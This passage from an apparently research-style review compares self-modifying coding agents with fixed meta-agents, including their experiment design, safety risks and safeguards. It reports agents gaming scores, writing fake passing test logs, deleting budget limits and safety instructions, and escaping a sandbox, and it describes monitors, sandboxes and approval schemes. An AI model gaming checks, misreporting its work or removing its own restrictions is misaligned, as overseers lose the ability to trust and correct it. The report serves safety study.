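The experiment should include a second pair of versions that start with a strong editor. If self-modification still helps when the first editor is already good, developers have a reason to accept its extra complexity. If it helps only when the first editor is poor, they can improve the editor once and then freeze it.

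The final test needs new tasks, ideally issues that programmers reported after the model's training ended, from many projects instead of mostly Django. Researchers should not use these tasks during the search or to choose the single agent they test from each run. They could also test editing skill directly by freezing editors from early and late in each run and measuring how much each one improves the same agent.

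The number of runs depends on how much the results vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points at the usual 5% level, when the final scores of separate runs have a standard deviation of s, each version needs about

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,s^2}{d^2}$$

runs. The DGM's three Polyglot runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so detecting a 5-point difference would take about four runs of each version, or slightly more because the formula is too optimistic for small numbers. The agents that Opus 4.7 designed for SWE-bench had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. With that much variation, each version would need about 26 runs.

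Such an experiment would have been unaffordable at the DGM's prices, but models have become much cheaper. At the 5 cents per issue that Xia and colleagues report for GPT-5 mini, a search with 8,000 tests would cost about $400, plus the cost of the edits. The tests for 52 such searches would cost about $21,000, slightly less than one run of the DGM in 2025.

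## Safety risks of each approach and what limits them

A search for better agents runs large amounts of code that no person has read and keeps the versions that score well. Both practices are risky whether a fixed meta-agent or the agent itself makes the edits. Self-modification adds risks because a mistake can end up in the program that makes the next edit.

### Risks that both approaches share

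A coding agent needs a command shell, which also lets it delete files. Zhang and colleagues released the DGM's code with a warning that it executes untrusted programs written by a model. They consider overtly malicious actions highly unlikely with their models and settings, but caution that the code may still be destructive if the model is not capable enough or does not act as people intend. Accidents are probably the more common danger. An agent that tries to empty a temporary folder but gets the path wrong can do as much damage as one that intends harm. Fixed meta-agents such as Meta Agent Search and Meta-Harness carry the same risk because they also have to run each new design to score it.

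The other risk shared by both approaches is that the benchmark score used to select agents can miss unsafe behavior. The tests in a software benchmark don't check whether the agent copied a password into a log file or installed an unknown package. In the DGM paper, Zhang and colleagues warn that changes selected only for benchmark performance could introduce vulnerabilities even as the score rises, and that repeated rounds could amplify the problem.

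A search can also raise the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure, which Zhang and colleagues call objective hacking. They used the DGM to work on a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes made up the output of tools it had not run. One agent got a perfect score on this task without fixing the fault. This kind of hacking happened more often when the agents could see the checking code, although Zhang and colleagues give no counts.

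A fixed designer can also produce an agent that is fitted to the visible score. The AgentSWE agent that relied on prepared scripts and did worse on hidden tasks came from such a designer. The designer broke no rule, but a loop that uses only the visible score can't distinguish this fitting from real improvement.

### What self-modification adds

A bad edit by a fixed meta-agent damages the agent it is working on, whereas a bad edit by a self-modifying agent can damage the agent that makes later edits. False tool reports are one way this might happen. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which took part in the research, reports that the model produced a fake log in which its tests had passed. The log then became part of the model's context, so the model later treated its changes as tested.

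This mistake may cause an agent to fail a benchmark task, but an agent that makes it while editing itself may pass an untested change to all its descendants. The DGM's benchmark tests will probably eliminate a change that breaks the agent, but may not eliminate one that only makes its reports less reliable. So far, the observed damage has been to performance, as in the Gödel Agent trials that ended with a worse agent. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the DGM's agents, so a safety fault passing from an agent to its descendants is still a prediction.

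The loss of safety instructions has a clearer precedent. In the STOP experiments, GPT-4 deleted the budget limits that the researchers had written into the improver's prompt. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), which describes another system that edits its own scaffold, warns that the agent may remove safety restrictions from the scaffold, or bypass a task and get the answer directly.

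A model can remove a restriction without any intention to escape it. If an instruction has no effect on the score, the loop has no reason to reject an edit that happens to drop it. Suppose each edit has a 2% chance of deleting a particular instruction, and no later edit restores it. The chance that the instruction survives n edits is then

$$P(n) = 0.98^{\,n}$$

Suppose each edit a self-modifying agent makes has an independent 2% chance of introducing a safety problem. The chance of avoiding any such problem is 89% after six edits, the number that led to the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent on software repairs, but only 36% after 50. The 2% is an invented figure, and nobody seems to have measured the real one.

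The loss becomes more likely if a safety measure adds time or expense. SICA's formula gives a quarter of its weight to speed, measured against a limit of 300 seconds. A safety check that adds 30 seconds to each task therefore lowers an agent's value by 0.025, as much as a drop of 5 points in its benchmark score. Unless the check also improves the agent's answers, a version without it gets a higher value. The same incentive applies to the overseer that cancels bad work, which SICA's agent can also rewrite.

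A fixed meta-agent avoids only part of this problem. Its own instructions do not change, but it can still delete a restriction from the task agents it edits.

Repeated editing can also make code hard to understand. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, rewrote an agent that improves programs for machine learning and similar work. In eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting agents are complex, and that it is unclear which parts improve performance and which are useless leftovers.

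The researchers found that one rule in the final agent had no effect. The rule is meant to stop the agent from submitting a result that scored well by luck. It penalises each candidate for its distance from the median score of the best candidates, but the penalty leaves their order unchanged. When the researchers replayed the rule on finished runs, it never changed which candidate the agent chose. A reviewer who read this code quickly would see a safeguard and might rely on it.

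Despite the paper's title, all the rewrites in the main AIDE² run were made by a fixed editor, an agent that people designed and ran on Claude Opus 4.7. Code can therefore become hard to read under either approach, but with self-modification this can also happen to the editor's own code.

Zhang and colleagues also warn in *Hyperagents* that self-modifying systems could change far faster than people can audit them. In the published runs, AIDE² proposed about one rewrite every two hours, and the DGM produced about six new agents a day. An engineer could read that many changes, though perhaps not understand all of them. The concern applies mainly to future systems that are faster and cheaper, or to many searches running at once.

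### What a fixed meta-agent avoids and what it passes on

A fixed meta-agent cannot lose its instructions or acquire a broken tool during a run. If its prompt forbids giving agents internet access, that rule will still be in the prompt at the last iteration. The model may not always obey the rule, but a reviewer knows what instructions it had.

The drawback is that omissions from the prompt also persist. If the prompt doesn't mention prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or file an agent will read, the meta-agent might write 30 agents that all copy unfiltered web pages into their prompts. A self-modifying agent could in principle add a filter and pass it on, but a search that scores only ordinary tasks does little to favor that change.

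*EvoSafeHarness* (2026) provides some evidence that the choice of designer affects safety. It describes a search for scaffolds that protect agents from attack, and tests several models as the designer, with Kimi-K2.5 always as the model under attack. The resulting scaffolds were about equally useful but differed widely in safety, though luck may account for some of the spread because the study ran only one search per condition. Starting the search with measures taken from existing defences also helped it find safety rules for particular kinds of work, so people can supply some of what a designer lacks before the search begins.

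An agent's design can also make it less safe than the model it uses. A model might refuse a harmful request given in full, but if a scaffold splits the request into small jobs for separate model calls, each call may receive only a part that looks harmless. The model's safety training is the same in every call, but no call contains enough information for the model to refuse.

*OpenART* (2026) tested attacks on 75 combinations of model and scaffold to estimate how much the scaffold contributes to such weaknesses. Differences between models accounted for 73.6% of the variation in how often the attacks succeeded, and differences between scaffolds for 25.2%. These shares depend on which models and scaffolds were included, but a quarter of the variation is enough to make a safety test of the model alone inadequate. Each new scaffold therefore needs its own test, whichever approach produced it.

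### Measurements of safety during a search

The effect of a search on safety depends partly on whether safety counts towards the score. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) tested this with scaffolds that combine several agents. In its "blue" mode, which searches for both safety and ability, scores on safety benchmarks rose by an average of 79.4%, while ability stayed the same or improved. The paper's word "uplift" suggests that this percentage is relative to the starting score, in which case it could mean a rise from 50 to about 90 or from 10 to about 18.

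Rosser and Foerster found that scaffolds vulnerable to attack emerged in "red" mode while the search was also optimising ability. This mode is a stress test, so the result does not show how often an ordinary search would produce such scaffolds, but it does show that a rising ability score does not guarantee safety.

Safety can also decline when nobody is trying to weaken it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended and sometimes harmful ways. In the experiments, agents' safety alignment got worse as they accumulated memories of earlier work, and agents introduced security vulnerabilities when they created and reused tools. Even agents built on leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, had these problems.

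Memory and tools are among the main things self-modifying agents add to themselves. The hyperagents wrote notes for later versions, while SICA and the DGM built new editing tools. An agent can add both without changing the rest of its code or its model weights. The finding about memory may also matter for fixed meta-agents. Meta-Harness never changes its designer's code, but the designer reads a growing collection of logs and earlier designs. It is not yet known whether such reading makes a designer less careful about safety.

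AIDE² had a more encouraging result. Srikanth and colleagues tested its agents on writing faster kernels (small programs for graphics processors), a type of task the search had not used. The agents could measure a kernel's speed only in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train neural networks and checked how much of the gain remained. They counted a case as reward hacking, which the DGM paper calls objective hacking, when the measured gain did not carry over to real use.

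| Agent | Cases of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% |
| Best agent after 50 steps | 39% |
| Final agent | 32% |
| Research agent designed by people | 39% |

The test had 38 cases, so the drop in the rate means 12 cases instead of 21. The difference is about two standard errors if the cases are independent, but some may involve the same kernel. The final agent's lead over the human-designed one is only three cases and could easily be due to chance. The measure also doesn't show intent, since a kernel can be faster in isolation than in a full program for innocent reasons.

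Srikanth and colleagues cannot say which rewrites caused the drop. One candidate is a sentence that the search added to every prompt for writing code, with a reminder that hidden data will determine the final score and an instruction to prefer robust solutions. If that sentence caused most of the drop, people could add it to any agent by hand. The study needs independent confirmation because it comes from the company that built the system and follows a single line of agents.

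None of these measurements compares a fixed editor with a self-modifying one under equal conditions. The experiments with the DGM, DGM-H and SelfSearch did make this comparison, but they measured task performance. The claim that self-modification is less safe therefore rests on reasoning about how it works, not on a measured difference.

### Isolation and limits

The most basic safeguard is a sandbox, an environment that isolates a program from the rest of the computer and from the internet. DGM-H runs its agents in Docker containers, a common type of sandbox, with a restricted workspace and no general access to outside networks. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, the damage stays inside the container. A sandbox does not protect against faults that appear after someone starts using the finished agent outside it.

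Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, supposedly isolated agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported this in an investigation published that August. The agents' task was to attack computer systems, which makes an escape more likely than in a search for better coding agents. But such a search also needs stronger isolation as the agents it produces become more capable.

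Limits on time, memory and computing power stop endless loops and keep a faulty agent from using up the budget. They are less useful against actions that take only a moment, such as deleting a database. They also have to be kept where the agent can't edit them, as the STOP researchers found. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses* applies this rule to all its safeguards. In that system, a fixed program runs the agent, and a separate check rejects any edit that reaches beyond the scaffold. The agent that proposes edits also has limited network access.

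### Protecting the score

In the DGM experiment on false tool reports, objective hacking was more frequent when agents could read the checking code, which supports hiding that code from them. But the agent with the false perfect score emerged even though Zhang and colleagues had hidden it. Protecting the scoring program isn't enough if it relies on records that the agent's own code produces, so the outer loop should collect those records itself.

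The separation is sometimes weaker than it looks. For example, the DGM's diagnosis prompt includes the hidden tests. In AIDE², a bug in one task's scoring script made it crash on every test case whenever one failed. The final agent contains a small patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the search repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. That is reassuring about this patch, but it also means that code written by the search could affect an evaluation that was supposed to be independent. A patch that concealed failures might also have raised the score, and the loop could have kept it for the same reason.

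AIDE² otherwise has one of the more careful scoring arrangements. While an agent works on a task, it sees only a public score. It then submits one solution, which the outer loop scores on private data. The agent's grade is its average private score across all tasks, so an agent that improves only on the public data gets no credit. The loop accepts a rewritten agent only if its grade is the highest so far.

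This method catches solutions that are fitted to the visible data, but the editor reads the grades of earlier agents, so over 99 rewrites the private grade itself becomes a target. Srikanth and colleagues therefore also tested the final agent on four benchmarks that were not used in the search, where it matched or beat the one designed by people. Darzi and colleagues also separate the problems that guide their search from those used for the final score, and they warn that a search can keep a line of agents that the checker later rejects.

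The more serious limit is that a hidden test measures only what its designers thought to include. Testing a program's speed on private data, for example, does not show whether the agent leaked a password while writing the program. Zhang and colleagues likewise say in *Hyperagents* that withholding the test tasks prevents the answers from leaking but does not stop agents from gaming the scores used during the search.

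Robeyns and colleagues suggest adding safety tests to SICA's benchmarks, so that each new agent has to pass them before it becomes the next editor. This would make the loop more likely to keep safety measures that it might otherwise discard. The AgentBreeder results suggest that a search can produce safer agents when it selects for safety test scores, at least as far as the tests can measure safety. A strict minimum score would be better than a weighted average, because an average lets an agent make up for poor safety with higher speed or accuracy.

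### Records, approval and freezing

The DGM's archive contains every version that could still edit code, along with the changes that produced each one. Sakana AI says this record made the objective hacking easy to find. Zhang and colleagues keep more for DGM-H, including all prompts, tool calls, outputs, code changes and failures, and they have published the logs. A record also lets developers return to an earlier version.

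A record helps only if someone examines it and can trust it. The fake test log shows why an agent's own account isn't enough. Robeyns and colleagues consider it a key safeguard that people can observe everything their system does, except messages that a model might hide in its written reasoning. A reader could miss those even in a complete log.

Human approval can stop a bad change before the search builds on it. People monitored the DGM run, but the loop tested each self-modification and decided whether to archive it without human approval. Requiring approval would have been practical at the scale of the DGM and AIDE² runs. AIDE² accepted seven rewrites in eight days, so a reviewer would have had about one to check each day. The DGM archived 41 working children in about two weeks, or roughly three a day, and any of them could become a parent.

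How well approval limits risk depends on the quality of the review. In AgentSWE, an AI judge scored the code of agents that failed completely nearly the same as the code of agents that worked. A human reviewer might do better, but could still be misled by something like the ineffective rule in AIDE²'s final agent. Reviewers therefore need test results as well as code, ideally from tests that the search never used.

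Freezing an improved meta-agent before use makes this review easier, because the owner can test one version thoroughly and the result stays valid as long as the code and the model stay the same. Freezing need not remove the benefit of earlier self-modification. In *Hyperagents*, some of the evolved meta-agents still worked well on a new task after Zhang and colleagues had frozen them. But freezing does not remove earlier faults, so a meta-agent that has already lost a safety instruction will keep working without it.

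An experiment with AIDE² suggests that freezing the editor may sacrifice little performance. Srikanth and colleagues ran two sets of searches from the same starting agent. One set used an editor that AIDE² had discovered, the other used the human-designed agent as the editor, and neither editor changed during the searches. After 50 steps, the average grades were 0.780 with the discovered editor and 0.782 with the human-designed one. Each set had only three searches, so a real difference could have gone unnoticed.

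Srikanth and colleagues propose that a new agent should replace the editor only if it runs the search better. They suggest this rule to make progress faster, but it would also improve safety. Every change of editor requires a new review, and the rule would prevent changes that bring no improvement.

### The case for and against self-editing

Zhang and colleagues argue that their experiments were safe because the agents worked in sandboxes on a narrow set of coding tasks, people monitored the results, and the agents were never used in real software projects. They are confident that the DGM work "was never unsafe" but say that larger versions could be unsafe. On *Hyperagents*, they add that keeping the scoring and the choice of parents fixed helps safety, and that today's safeguards may become strained or even unworkable as systems grow more capable.

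Zhang and colleagues also argue that self-modification could make agents safer. If the score included transparency or resistance to attack, the search could look for improvements in those too. In the experiment on false tool reports, another agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by reducing false reports, without objective hacking. They also suggest adding a part that the system cannot modify and that can evaluate and stop the rest.

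The argument against this relies on the same experiments. The agent that reduced the false reports scored 1.67, while the one that hacked the objective scored a perfect 2. A loop that kept the highest scorer would have chosen the wrong agent, and only a person reading the code could correct the mistake. Adding safety to the score helps when the score is accurate, but it also rewards agents that look safer than they are.

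Shao and colleagues go further and argue that current safety research overlooks the risks of agents that change themselves. A safety test normally examines one version of an agent, so if the agent later adds memories and tools, the results no longer describe the agent in use. Repeating the test after every change would solve this in principle, but it would slow the search and raise its cost, which would create pressure to test less. This is the main reason to think that editing driven by benchmarks weakens oversight, even if no single edit is dangerous. Wu and colleagues also call independent validation a central constraint on self-improving systems, though they are mainly concerned with whether the improvements are real.

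The two sides disagree less about the published experiments than about what will happen as the systems grow. The claim that those experiments were contained is credible, since the researchers found no harmful behaviour and have released their logs, but it does not cover people who download the code and run it with fewer precautions. The fear of a runaway process goes well beyond the evidence. *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a review of influential papers on language models, counts AIDE²'s eight-day run as a documented result but treats a self-accelerating "intelligence explosion" as speculation.

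The risks have stayed limited partly because the weights are frozen. Robeyns and colleagues note that what an agent can gain by changing only its scaffold seems limited, and they expect higher risks if a system also updates its weights. They consider observation alone "clearly inadequate" for such systems. The DGM paper nevertheless describes letting the agent rewrite its own training script to update its model as an exciting direction for future work.
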